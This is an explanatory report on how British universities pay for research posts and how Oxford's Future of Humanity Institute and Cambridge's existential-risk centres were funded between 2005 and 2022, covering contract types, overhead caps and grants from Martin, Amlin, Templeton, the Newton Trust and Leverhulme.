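# University Posts and Research Funding for Existential-Risk Scholars

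## How universities pay for research posts, and who funds this field

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Researchers in the field study how likely such outcomes are and how to make them less likely, looking at causes such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. They work alongside people who study global catastrophic risk, the risk of very great worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. The two main university centres have both been in England. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in April 2024. The philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)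 at Cambridge in 2012.

Existential-risk research has trouble finding money. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the institute, Sandberg (2024), who was a researcher there, observes that academic funders prefer work with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear home in one discipline. The institute, which started with money from a single benefactor, had none of these. People often conflate three questions about how the field has fared since then: how much money it had, who gave it, and whether any of it secured a lasting place in a university.

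### Where a salary comes from

Core funding, a university's own recurring income, is the safest money for research posts because no outside donor can end a post it pays for. Much of it comes from tuition fees. In England, some also comes from Research England, a public body. It distributes most of its research money according to the quality of each university's research, which it measures through a national exercise every five to seven years. Universities may spend this money on whatever research they choose.

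Such posts are scarce. Under the University of Oxford's *Contract type* guidance, a department should offer a permanent contract only where general university income pays for the post and the work is essential to the department's future plans. Oxford also expects departments to meet long-term teaching needs with associate professorships or similar posts. A research institute that teaches no degree receives no undergraduate fees, so its members' most likely route to a permanent post is through a philosophy, engineering or politics department that needs a teacher.

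Most researchers are paid from project grants instead. A project grant pays for a stated piece of work over a stated period, and the job normally ends when the grant does. The researcher also has to work on the grant's topic. Sandberg recalls that in FHI's early years its staff sometimes had to work on less relevant subjects to bring in money.

An unrestricted grant, which the recipient may spend on any of its work, removes that second problem. It can also pay a researcher between projects. But it does little for long-term job security, because the jobs end when the grant runs out. If one donor funds many of these jobs, they can all end when that donor decides to stop.

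With an endowment, the donor gives capital and the university spends only the yield. At a payout of 4 per cent a year, a professorship that costs £120,000 a year needs £3 million. Once the university holds the capital, the chair continues even if the donor loses interest, goes bankrupt or dies. But the same £3 million would employ eight researchers at £75,000 a year each for five years, and a funder who thinks the danger is close may well prefer that.

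### Tenure in Britain and the open-ended contract

North American universities still give tenure, a permanent post with strong protection against dismissal. British universities once commonly gave academics a similar post, which lasted until retirement, and could dismiss them only for "good cause", such as serious misconduct or incapacity (Court, 1997, *Memories of jobs for life*). But this protection was incomplete. In 1988 the University of Hull dismissed Edgar Page, a lecturer since 1966, as redundant, arguing that his terms of appointment allowed it, and his appeals failed.

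The Education Reform Act 1988 ended the general practice. It created commissioners with power to rewrite university statutes so that every university could make academics redundant. Staff appointed before 20 November 1987 kept their old protection, but lost it if they were later promoted. The commissioners also had to have regard to academic freedom, so that nobody would risk their job by voicing unpopular opinions. The Act's definition of redundancy is the important part for research centres, because it includes cases where a university has stopped, or intends to stop, the activity for which it employed the person. Closing a centre is therefore itself a ground for ending the jobs in it, provided that the reason is sufficient in the circumstances.

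Court, who worked for the lecturers' union, thought short contracts were a bigger threat than the loss of tenure. Among academics in post in 1995, 86 per cent of those who had started before 1990 had permanent contracts, compared with only 22 per cent of those who had started in 1994/95. This comparison exaggerates the change, because many people who took short contracts in the 1980s had left by 1995 and so were not counted in the older group. Still, three-quarters of the newcomers were on fixed-term contracts.

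Later regulations gave fixed-term staff some help. According to Imperial College London's *Consultation guidance for Managers* (2026), a person who has worked for one employer on fixed-term contracts for four consecutive years becomes permanent, or "open-ended", unless the employer can justify another fixed term. The new contract has no end date, but it may still depend on a grant.

The University of Manchester's *Policy and Procedure on Contracts of Employment* calls this arrangement a "finite funded permanent contract". Manchester tells staff on these contracts which grant pays for the post and when the money stops. On that date the contract does not end automatically, but the job "may be at risk", and the university begins a redundancy procedure. In July 2025 Manchester cut the qualifying period from four years to three, which helped about 300 people. UMUCU, the union branch there, welcomed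 the change but still described the contracts as "fixed-term contracts with enhanced redundancy terms". Those terms give staff three extra months of employment and a longer search for another job inside the university, which saves some people from redundancy. St Andrews UCU's *Resources for staff on fixed-term contracts* tells members that the main gain is wording they can use when applying for a mortgage or a visa.

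Oxford separates the categories more sharply. It has an open-ended, externally funded contract for posts whose outside funding looks likely to continue, but does not allow it for academic staff, whom it treats separately from researchers. So a researcher can spend a decade at a British university on a contract with no end date and still not hold a fully permanent post, which also requires a salary that does not depend on a particular grant.

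### Overheads, and how a gift can cost money

A researcher needs an office, a library, computers and somebody to run the payroll. Accountants call these expenses indirect costs, or overheads, because no single project causes them. British universities use a common method, known as TRAC, to work out the full economic cost of their activities, which is everything they spend plus a margin for future investment.

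Few funders pay that much. Research councils, the public bodies that award grants by competition and peer review, typically pay 80 per cent of a project's full cost, according to Leeds Trinity University's guidance for staff. Many charities pay only direct costs. The Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026) reports that research at 128 institutions in England and Northern Ireland cost £16.4 billion and brought in £10.9 billion. Research councils covered 69.8 per cent of the cost of the research they funded, UK charities 55.8 per cent and European Union bodies 55.7 per cent. Universities covered the £5.5 billion gap with other income, especially overseas students' fees.

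The largest effective-altruist funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), also pays modest overheads. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good, and part of it gives priority to existential risk. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* caps overhead payments to universities at 10 per cent of direct costs, so a project with $100 of direct costs can receive at most $110. If the university's real overheads are 60 per cent of direct costs, the project costs $160, and the university must find the other $50 itself.

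Funders outside the movement also cap overheads. The Hewlett Foundation's *A step toward supporting the true cost of nonprofits' work* sets a presumed rate of 10 per cent for universities, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Foundation Relations Administrative Fee Information* lists the Gates Foundation at 10 per cent and the Ford Foundation at 20. The Leverhulme Trust, a large British charity that supports research in many fields, pays no overheads, according to Grantable's applicant guide, *Leverhulme Trust*.

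Leverhulme grants attract a state subsidy that some other donations do not. Research England gives universities extra money in proportion to their research income from charities, but generally counts only grants awarded through open competition and peer review. HESA's *Finance record 2022/23* (2023), the official guidance on recording this income, names Leverhulme among eight charities whose grants universities can generally assume will qualify. Grants from overseas charities can also qualify, as can grants made without an open call, if the charity took outside expert advice and had let other universities know that they could apply. A gift from a donor who simply chose one institute does not qualify, so it costs the university more than a qualifying grant of the same size when neither covers overheads.

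Part of the loss is notional, because full economic cost includes that margin for investment, and adding one philosopher to an existing building raises the university's costs by less than the average charge. But a group of forty needs its own floor and someone to handle its contracts. Universities also knowingly accept such losses to win grants they want, so a shortfall on overheads mainly rules out subjects they had little interest in. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026) warns departments that a bid for one of the trust's ten-year centres will mean unpaid staff time and perhaps one doctoral studentship, at the university's expense, for every £1 million of grant. Glasgow is preparing to bid anyway.

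### Sorting the funders

Research councils such as UK Research and Innovation, the European Research Council and the US National Science Foundation fund research with public money, and other academics judge the applications.

Research councils and general foundations make up the mainstream funders, which support many fields and have no commitment to effective altruism. One such foundation, the Leverhulme Trust (2024), handled nearly 4,000 applications that year, made 661 awards and committed £120 million. All its income comes from investments, according to the Charity Commission's *The Leverhulme Trust* entry, so it does not have to satisfy a living donor. It does not usually set themes. It also discourages bids for the "continuing activity" of established groups, according to the University of Manchester's *The Leverhulme Trust* page. Such grants can start a centre but are poorly suited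 to sustaining one.

Effective-altruist funders, of which Coefficient Giving is by far the largest, are also fairly easy to recognise because they state their principles. Rich individuals from the technology industry are harder to classify. Tallinn is a founder of CSER as well as a donor, and gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. CSER had received over $200,000 from that fund by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which passed it on as research grants. The institute also campaigns and has firm views on artificial intelligence, so it is hardly a neutral foundation.

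These donors could reasonably be counted with the effective altruists. They support many of the same people, largely because they too already believe existential risk deserves priority. The case against is that they answer to nobody in the movement. Tallinn helped to found his own centre, and Musk follows his own enthusiasms. Classifying donors by the origin of their money doesn't settle the question, because it would make Coefficient Giving a technology donor too. Its main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

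Estimates of how far the field depends on its supporters vary with whose money is counted. Sandberg reports that FHI researchers won $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants, in 2015. A count of effective-altruist money alone excludes that sum, but a count of all money from people already convinced of the cause includes it. The first count is useful for judging how far the field depends on one movement, and the second for judging whether it could survive on funding from outsiders. Anyone who gives a single percentage for "dependence" should say which of these they are measuring.

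The Templeton foundations are also hard to classify. They spend the fortune of the investor John Templeton on many fields and have no tie to effective altruism, so they are mainstream by the definition above. But they favour what they call "big questions", including purpose, the nature of reality and the relation of science to religion, and research on humanity's ultimate future fits this philosophical agenda unusually well. A Templeton grant is therefore good evidence that a centre can find money outside the movement, but weaker evidence than a Leverhulme or research council grant that academics at large value the work.

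### Two measures of dependence

A centre's "dependence" on a donor can mean the donor's share of its income or the number of posts that would vanish if the donor left. A hypothetical centre might have ten researchers and a budget of £1 million a year. Four are lecturers with permanent posts, whose salaries the university would pay anyway if they went back to full-time teaching. The other six are on grants.

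| Source | Gives each year | What the money pays for | Posts lost if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective-altruist foundation | £600,000 | Four lecturers' time away from teaching (£240,000); workshops, visitors and scholarships (£300,000); one researcher (£60,000) | 1 |
| General foundation | £300,000 | £60,000 towards each of five researchers | 5 |
| Software entrepreneur | £100,000 | The remaining £20,000 for each of the same five | 5 |

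The effective-altruist foundation provides 60 per cent of the centre's income. If it withdrew, the lecturers would return to teaching and the workshops would stop, but only one person would lose a job. The entrepreneur provides 10 per cent, but five people would lose their jobs without him, because the general foundation pays its share of their salaries only if someone else pays the rest.

If the entrepreneur is counted as an effective altruist, the movement's share of income rises from 60 to 70 per cent, and the number of posts it accounts for rises from one to six.

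Both measures have weaknesses. Income is easier to find because it appears in accounts, but accounting rules can distort it. British universities record a new donation or endowment in full in the year it arrives, so a donor whose gift is meant to last five years can look dominant in the first year and absent in the next four. Counting the posts that depend on a funder requires guessing what others would do if that funder left. The university might pay two of the five researchers for a year, or a new donor might appear. The count can also include the same post twice. The posts in the table add up to eleven, although the centre has only ten people and four of them are safe, because the same five people need both the general foundation and the entrepreneur. If the entrepreneur had endowed a chair instead, the centre would lose no posts when he left, even though his gift would still supply income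 every year.

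## Oxford from 2005 to 2014: a benefactor, an insurer and a European project

In June 2005 James Martin, who had made a fortune from writing, lecturing and consulting on information technology, gave the University of Oxford £60 million for a new interdisciplinary research school. *Oxford tackles the future* (Physics Today, 2005) reported that the school had no real physical base and existed to help Oxford researchers think about future threats and opportunities. Martin told The Independent that some of the century's problems "could threaten the future of humanity itself". FHI opened later that year with a small part of his money.

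Bostrom had come to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy as a postdoctoral fellow and had met Martin some years before the gift. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (Ough, 2024) reports that Bostrom heard of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher, and took his case to the university's fundraising office. According to institute legend, he also sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors, but Ough found that the details had become hazy. FHI began with a donor who already shared its concerns. Martin remained interested, and Sandberg recalls him speaking up for the institute when he visited Oxford.

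The first grant paid for a few people for three years, and Bostrom hired three researchers. With later extensions, the grant came to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. The school asked little in return. FHI's job was to watch for long-term issues that cut across the other institutes' subjects, and the school's director, Ian Goldin, pressed all the institutes to show how their research could change policy.

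Martin's gift endowed the school rather than FHI, which received grants from the school for fixed periods. The James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* (2010) lists FHI as one of 29 institutes and programmes. Two other subjects on that list, science and civilization and energy materials, had professorships named after Martin, but Bostrom appears simply as "professor of philosophy".

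FHI also had no project in the school's next round of expansion. In 2009 Martin pledged another $50 million to match new gifts from other people, and the school, since renamed the Oxford Martin School, reports that 30 donors supported 19 projects.

### ENHANCE, 2006 to 2008

FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, used European Union money to study the ethics of using biotechnology to improve healthy people rather than treat the sick. CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, lists the project's four subjects as cognition, mood, physical performance in sport, and longer life. A team in Bristol coordinated the work. FHI took on cognition together with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, an Oxford philosophy centre whose offices it shared.

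In European projects of this kind, researchers promise certain outputs, called "deliverables", in advance. The ENHANCE partners promised to document scientific advances, assess them philosophically, help policymakers and inform the public, through workshops, a conference, academic papers, popular articles and a website. None of these objectives concerned human extinction. Sandberg says that FHI aimed to produce the deliverables while keeping a protected space for the questions its members really cared about.

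Still, human enhancement was one of the institute's main interests in its first years, and Bostrom and Sandberg had both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of people who wanted to improve human biology radically. FHI began to wind down its enhancement work around 2010, after its members concluded that the subject would probably matter less in the coming years than global catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. ENHANCE led the institute to favour one of its interests at the expense of the others, but this distorted its research less than having to work on a subject it would never have chosen.

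### A second grant from the Martin School

The next large grant suited FHI much better. In 2011 it won money from the Oxford Martin School for a Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, with Bostrom as director. Sandberg puts the school's contribution at £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014, and a private donor added £225,000. The school's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* gives slightly wider dates, from 2011 to 2015.

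The programme's subjects included machine intelligence and existential risk. FHI hired its first technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. According to the school, the programme's results include Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 bestseller about the dangers of machines more capable than people, and a paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that became famous for its estimate that automation might threaten 47 per cent of jobs.

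Even this grant paid only for short posts. In February 2012 the programme advertised a research fellowship lasting one year full-time or two years part-time, with a salary of £29,099 to £39,107 a year, according to *New position with the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* (2012), a notice that Sandberg forwarded to a mailing list.

It also did not cover everyone. *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a late-2012 online appeal to donors, reports that FHI was paying Armstrong and Sandberg out of unrestricted money until it could find grants for them. Armstrong described the prospects for academic funding as "a bit iffy", though a colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was more hopeful. FHI had little unrestricted money to cover such gaps.

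### Amlin and the models that insurers share

About six months later, the Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013) announced a three-year collaboration with Amlin, a London company that sold insurance and reinsurance (insurance for insurers). Amlin would pay for three full-time researchers and a project leader under Bostrom's direction. It would contribute £0.9 million in total, or about £75,000 a year for each of the four.

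Amlin faced a problem with the way insurers estimate the cost of rare disasters. They use complex mathematical models, and many of them use the same ones. If a popular model underestimates the damage from a certain kind of hurricane, every insurer that relies on it will charge too little and set aside too little money, and they will all be short at once when the hurricane arrives. This can happen even if each company acts sensibly from its own point of view. Banks and investors had made a similar shared mistake before 2008 with models of American mortgages.

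The main product was a scoring system. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015), it appeared in November 2015 in a white paper by 30 people, six of them from Oxford and most of the rest from insurers, brokers and firms that sell models. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party's *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance* sorts the sources of the problem into three groups: the models and their data, the way companies and markets are organised, and the habits of the people who use the results. A company could score its own practices on such factors, though the working party meant the score only as a rough sign of whether those practices were raising or lowering the shared risk. It also advised the industry to keep a variety of models in use and to test what would happen if a major model had a serious flaw.

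This was close to FHI's own interests. In 2010 Sandberg, Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand had published a paper about calculations that put the chance of some catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. They argued that the chance of a mistake in the calculation is usually far higher than that, so the result is much less reassuring than it seems. They applied the argument to fears that particle accelerators might destroy the planet. An insurer who trusts a catastrophe model too much makes a similar error with smaller stakes.

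Sandberg judges that the insurance work was useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it over to a collaboration with another Oxford institute. Ough says the funding obliged FHI to do the research, but that Sandberg found it fascinating.

### Adding up the income

Sandberg's history gives these figures for FHI's funding before effective-altruist foundations became important.

| Source | Years | Amount |
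|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1,300,000 |
| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1,200,000 |
| Private donor to the same programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £900,000 |
| Other private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Total | | £4,385,000 |

On these figures, the Martin School provided 57 per cent of the money, private donors 22 per cent and Amlin 21 per cent. Sandberg gives the split for 2005 to 2016 as 60 per cent from the school and 20 per cent each from private donors and Amlin, which matches these shares when they are rounded to the nearest ten. The match is closer if the £760,000 already includes the £225,000, which would make the total £4.16 million and the shares 60, 18 and 22 per cent.

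The split can't be a complete account of the institute's income, however. It omits ENHANCE, for which Sandberg gives no sum. It also omits the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants to FHI researchers, which were worth more than Amlin's whole contribution, and the European Research Council's later €2 million grant. Much of the money from these last two sources would have been for work after 2016, so leaving it out makes little difference to the picture before 2015. ENHANCE does date from the early years, but including it probably wouldn't change the ranking. If Oxford's share of the project's funding had been £300,000, the Martin School would still have provided 53 per cent of the institute's income.

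None of the large sums came from an effective-altruist funder. The movement was only taking shape in these years, and although some of the private individuals may have belonged to it, they gave less than a quarter of the total. Even so, most of FHI's money did not come from mainstream sources. Martin and the individual donors together account for nearly four-fifths of the listed income. Martin cared about the future of humanity and believed that this could be a "make or break century", and the individual donors presumably gave because they too thought the subject important. The Martin School could be considered more of an outsider, since it was part of the university, had its own director and chose to fund FHI a second time, but it was spending Martin's money on a purpose he had set.

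The European Union and Amlin were the funders most clearly from outside the field, and both wanted something specific. Amlin provided a fifth of the income over the decade, but it mattered more than that share suggests because its money paid for four jobs at the same time.

### Less relevant work, and a great deal of it

Sandberg quotes a comment in which somebody at FHI complained about this on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The writer explained that the institute's research was scattered because it lacked unrestricted funds and any guarantee of future money. Without enough private donors, "we have to chase academic funding pots", which meant doing some work less relevant to the problems FHI thought important. The writer was addressing potential donors and hoped they would not hold that work against the institute, and so had some reason to stress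 the damage.

The university also required candidates for FHI posts to seem likely to produce research that other academics could understand, and academics from outside FHI sat on the appointment panels. Sandberg explained some neuroscience to a panel from the Faculty of Philosophy and got the job. He says the need to satisfy such panels limited some of the institute's other choices.

FHI published a great deal for an institute with only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, five books, and 20 reprints and translations, and it had 32 more papers in preparation. If the four of them wrote all the journal papers, they averaged one each about every two months, but the count may well include work by unpaid associates.

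These totals don't answer the complaint, which was about subjects, not quantity. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of the work may have been done to satisfy grants, and an institute with a contract to study enhancement would be expected to publish many papers on it. The work FHI still did on catastrophe is better evidence against the complaint. In 2008 it held a conference and workshops on global catastrophic risk that helped to turn scattered researchers into a field, and Bostrom co-edited a book on the subject for Oxford University Press.

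The evidence from after 2011 supports the complaint. Once FHI had a grant that named machine intelligence and existential risk among its subjects, it could hire people to work on them directly. Bostrom's own thinking also contributed to the change, since he realised how large the AI problem was only after he began a book on existential risk in 2009. But restricted funding seems to have slowed the institute, even if it never stopped the most important work. Sandberg concluded that long-term funding with fewer restrictions on topic is more valuable than a large amount of funding.

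### Contracts of two or three years

FHI gave its researchers contracts of two or three years, which Sandberg describes as a deliberate policy. He writes that firing people was "basically impossible" at Oxford, so a short contract was the only way to part with someone who turned out to be a poor fit. It also let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates. He estimates that FHI offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent of the people it hired, and believes the system favoured people who loved the work over careerists. The system must also have favoured people who could afford to be unemployed after two years.

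With grants of about three years, FHI could hardly have promised anyone a decade, but it seems to have preferred short contracts even after its funding improved. In 2018, when Open Philanthropy's grants had made the institute rich by its own standards, its new scheme for young researchers still offered two years, although that was partly a training programme. The policy also meant that most people left before reaching four years, when their contracts would normally have become open-ended.

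Bostrom also spared his staff from teaching. Ough describes this as part of a shell that Bostrom built around them so that they could think without distraction. But not teaching cut them off from the usual route to a permanent post.

None of these grants created a permanent research post at FHI. At £3 million for a professorship, the £4.4 million on Sandberg's list would have endowed one chair, with about half the cost of a second left over. FHI could not use the money this way because each grant covered only a few years and much of the funding was for a particular project.

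## Cambridge from 2012 to 2022: Templeton and Leverhulme money

CSER had very little money when Price, Rees and Tallinn announced it in November 2012. It did not yet have premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a 2013 post for effective altruists. Price held Cambridge's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy. Rees was the Astronomer Royal, a former president of the Royal Society and, until 2012, Master of Trinity College. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to house CSER. Tallinn gave seed money for lectures, workshops and staff time to write grant applications.

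Some of that money bought part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time from FHI so that he could manage CSER as well. Price had contacted FHI after the launch to suggest joint applications, and FHI gave the new centre's success the highest priority. Victoria Elenowitz, who ran a New York investment fund, and Matt Wage then added to Tallinn's gift. CSER described Wage as a member of 80,000 Hours, an effective-altruist organisation that gives careers advice. Effective altruism therefore had a small part in CSER's funding almost from the start. These gifts paid for events, publicity and fundraising, but the founders looked to academic funders to pay for a research team.

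### Two near misses

In January 2013 Price, Rees and Bostrom applied to the European Research Council for five years of funding for a research team. They led the bid, called "A New Science of Existential Risk", with Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist known for his work on sustainability and future generations. Reviewers ranked the application highly and it passed the first two rounds, but the council did not select it in the final round. The applicants had always thought it a long shot, because they were asking for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional discipline. A bid to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council that autumn also ranked highly but failed.

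These accounts come from the applicants, who had reason to stress how close they came. Still, a subject that academics dismissed as science fiction would probably not have got through two rounds of a European competition. But the applicants did not win the funding, and in September 2015, almost three years after its launch, CSER had one researcher.

### "Managing Extreme Technological Risk", 2015 to 2018

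The first large grant came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of three grant-makers funded by John Templeton's fortune. It gave Price $2,744,668 for a project from October 2015 to September 2018, or about $915,000 a year. The foundation's project description, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, starts from "a preliminary model" of what people would need to study and manage such risks. Price's team would put parts of the model into practice and improve it as they learned what worked. They promised scientific papers, practical advice and a much larger community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who understood the problem.

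Unlike FHI's early European money, the Templeton grant paid CSER to do what its founders had set it up to do.

*New positions and recent hires* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) advertised four posts for the project. One researcher would examine how to evaluate extreme risks, including whether cost-benefit analysis can handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses and how much weight to give to future generations. Another would ask whether the culture of science is badly suited to managing such risks and, for instance, how much evidence scientists should want when a mistake could be catastrophic. A third would look for ways to make inventors more careful without discouraging invention. The fourth person would coordinate the projects and help raise money for the centre.

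The grant probably paid for at least four researchers. It was worth considerably more each year than four junior salaries, and the foundation lists among its results papers on decision theory and on forecasting developments in biological engineering, two subjects for which CSER had hired people in an earlier round. CSER grew from one researcher to eight over the year to August 2016 (*Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*, 2016), although other grants helped to pay for them.

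According to the same update, the centre could not use most of its grants to hire administrators, whom it badly needed, and all its funding was due to end in September 2018. Less than a year into the Templeton project, Ó hÉigeartaigh had made finding money for the years after 2018 the main long-term goal, ahead of further growth.

CSER continued after that date, and some of its staff took more senior posts. Catherine Rhodes, who had joined to work on biological risks and project management, became executive director in April 2019. SJ Beard, who had come to work on population ethics, became academic programme manager. Adrian Currie, who had studied the culture of science, remained only as an affiliate. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*, from September 2019, also lists a new twelve-month job on responsible innovation, funded mainly by the Templeton foundation.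 Responsible innovation was one of the original project's subjects, so Cambridge probably had money left at the official end date and permission to spend it.

### The Isaac Newton Trust and matching money

Some of CSER's funding after 2018 came from within Cambridge. The Isaac Newton Trust, which Trinity College created to support research and education at the university, reports that its trustees awarded CSER £668,145 over five years towards salaries at their March 2018 meeting. They made thirteen other grants that day, including some for microscopes, stem-cell research and bursaries for academics at risk. The largest of these was £100,000, and all thirteen together came to less than CSER's grant.

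The trust usually requires matching funding, so it pays only if the recipient also raises money elsewhere, normally outside the university. The match can be pound for pound or at another agreed rate. If CSER's was pound for pound, the grant and match together would have come to £1,336,290 over the five years, or about £267,000 a year, enough for three or four researchers. Matching helps with fundraising because each pound a donor gives brings in more from the trust, but a centre that loses its outside donors can lose the trust's money too.

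Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes report in *Fundraising Success* that philanthropists and foundations supplied the matching funds. They don't say which ones, but the supporters they thank for 2019 to 2024 include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute's fund, the environmental Grantham Foundation and the Blavatnik Family Foundation. These include both general philanthropies and donors already committed to the cause. Some of the salaries that the Newton Trust helped to pay may therefore also have depended on the committed donors.

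The two directors said the new money marked CSER's move from a "start-up" to an established part of the university. It lengthened the contracts, but CSER was still advertising fixed-term jobs. In September 2019 it was hiring one researcher with Newton Trust money until 2023 and another with Grantham money for 36 months, and a few months later it was recruiting up to four more on a grant that ran until August 2024.

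The Newton Trust's funding is also weaker evidence of outside approval than its generosity suggests. Rees had run Trinity for eight years and Price was a fellow there, so the trustees already knew the people whose centre they were supporting, whereas a European panel would not have. Nothing suggests that the trustees did them a favour.

### "A Science of Global Risk", 2019 to 2022

The Templeton World Charity Foundation made a second grant of $1,606,435 for December 2019 to November 2022, about 41 per cent less than its first. Rees directed the project. The foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes the earlier work as a successful "pilot project" and sets out three strands for the new one. Researchers would build tools to forecast global risks and model the connections between them, design policies with the people who would have to carry them out, and enlarge the group of officials,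 companies and scientists who used the results. The researchers promised academic papers, policy reports, two books and a range of work for the media.

CSER recruited three people for it, according to the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020). Lara Mani, a geoscientist who had developed video games to teach people about volcanic risk, would test ways of communicating global risks. Clarissa Rios Rojas, a molecular biologist with experience of security policy in Geneva, would work on public policy. Catherine Richards became Rees's part-time research assistant while she finished a doctorate in engineering. None of the three was hired mainly for forecasting and modelling, so researchers already at the centre presumably took on that strand.

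When the grant ended in November 2022, CSER still had its other funding, which ran until August 2024. The next big commitment came from the Future of Life Institute, which already believed in the cause and paid for a director from 2023.

### Three foundations called Templeton

The Templeton World Charity Foundation, often called simply "Templeton" in accounts of existential-risk funding, gave CSER two grants totalling about £3 million at the exchange rates of the time. It filed both under "Other Charitable Purposes" rather than under any of its main themes.

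The John Templeton Foundation is a separate body. Arizona State University's *Two funding paths from John Templeton Foundation* (2026) lists its six funding areas, which include the life sciences, character, free markets, and religion and science. Existential risk is not one of them, although a suitable project might fit under another area, and CSER did not include the foundation among the supporters it thanked in 2019. The foundation would also be hard to rely on for long. According to the University of St Andrews' *John Templeton Foundation* page, it gives priority to first projects of up to three years, and applicants for renewal must generally show how other sources will cover more than half the cost.

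The Templeton Religion Trust has funded a very different kind of work on existential risk. It gave £1.2 million for a three-year project led by Caroline Tee, an anthropologist of Islam. According to University of Chester's *Research project explores Muslim responses to existential risks facing humanity*, a team of five will work with English- and French-speaking Muslims to learn how the Qur'an and related texts shape their understanding of pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. Templeton Religion Trust's *From Optimism to Alarm* now lists the grant under the University of Glasgow. Tee argues that secular voices dominate discussion of these risks and that religious voices deserve more attention. The project studies how people think about catastrophe, so it widens the subject's academic audience without adding to the number of people trying to prevent catastrophes.

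### How the Leverhulme competition worked

The largest sum raised through CSER's efforts went to a different centre. In December 2014 the Leverhulme Trust announced a competition for new research centres, each of which could receive up to £10 million over ten years. Applicants could choose any topic. According to its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015), the trust wanted bold, "disruptive" research that drew on several disciplines and might change how people understood an important subject. Each British university could lead only one bid.

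That limit moved much of the competition inside the universities. Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a blog post by a university research officer, describes the process at one of them. Academics had a month and a half to submit three-page outlines, and ten groups did so. A panel from across the faculties then had to compare proposals that had nothing in common and guess which the trust would like. The officer wrote to congratulate one group and console the other nine. The officer also noted that a centre had to be so new that no equivalent existed anywhere in the world.

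Cambridge submitted a proposal from CSER and CRASSH for a centre on artificial intelligence, and it was one of four winners in the first round. The others were for forensic science at Dundee, the design of new materials at Liverpool and climate change at Sheffield (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). Cambridge and then trustees with no stake in the subject had to approve the proposal, so its success is the best evidence from these years that outsiders thought some of this work worth funding.

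The novelty rule probably affected what Cambridge proposed. To bid for a centre on existential risk, Cambridge would have had to explain what was new about it when FHI and CSER already existed. A centre on the long-term future of AI had fewer obvious rivals.

### The money for the Centre for the Future of Intelligence

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) opened in October 2016, with Price as its academic director. It had partners at Oxford under Bostrom, at Imperial College London under the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, and at Berkeley under the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Cambridge described it as a stand-alone centre that would work closely with CSER.

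None of the announcements by the trust, Cambridge or Oxford shows how the money was divided among the four universities, but the planned jobs allow a rough guess. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, expected about ten postdoctoral posts across the four, and in 2016 CSER said that five of the first ones would be in Cambridge. If the money was divided in proportion to the posts, Cambridge would have had £5 million and the other three about £1.7 million each. Cambridge also had to run the centre, so its share was probably larger. Bostrom expected the grant to let FHI expand its research significantly, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015).

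Only part of CFI's work concerned existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the safe long-term development of AI would be central to CFI, but that its remit would be broader than CSER's interest in catastrophe and superintelligence and would include nearer problems such as autonomous weapons. Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* describes ten projects. Some researchers worked on aligning AI reliably with human values, which counts as existential-risk research on almost any definition. Others studied AI's effects on democracy, the stories people tell about intelligent machines, and whether machine-learning systems are fair and make decisions people can understand.

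Any estimate of the existential-risk share can only be illustrative. If three of the ten projects belonged to the field and all ten cost the same, the field's share would be £3 million over ten years, about as much as CSER received from Templeton in six. Counting only work on superintelligence would lower that figure, and including work on autonomous weapons would raise it. Adding the whole £10 million to the field's income would more than triple the £3 million estimate and make mainstream support look much stronger than it was.

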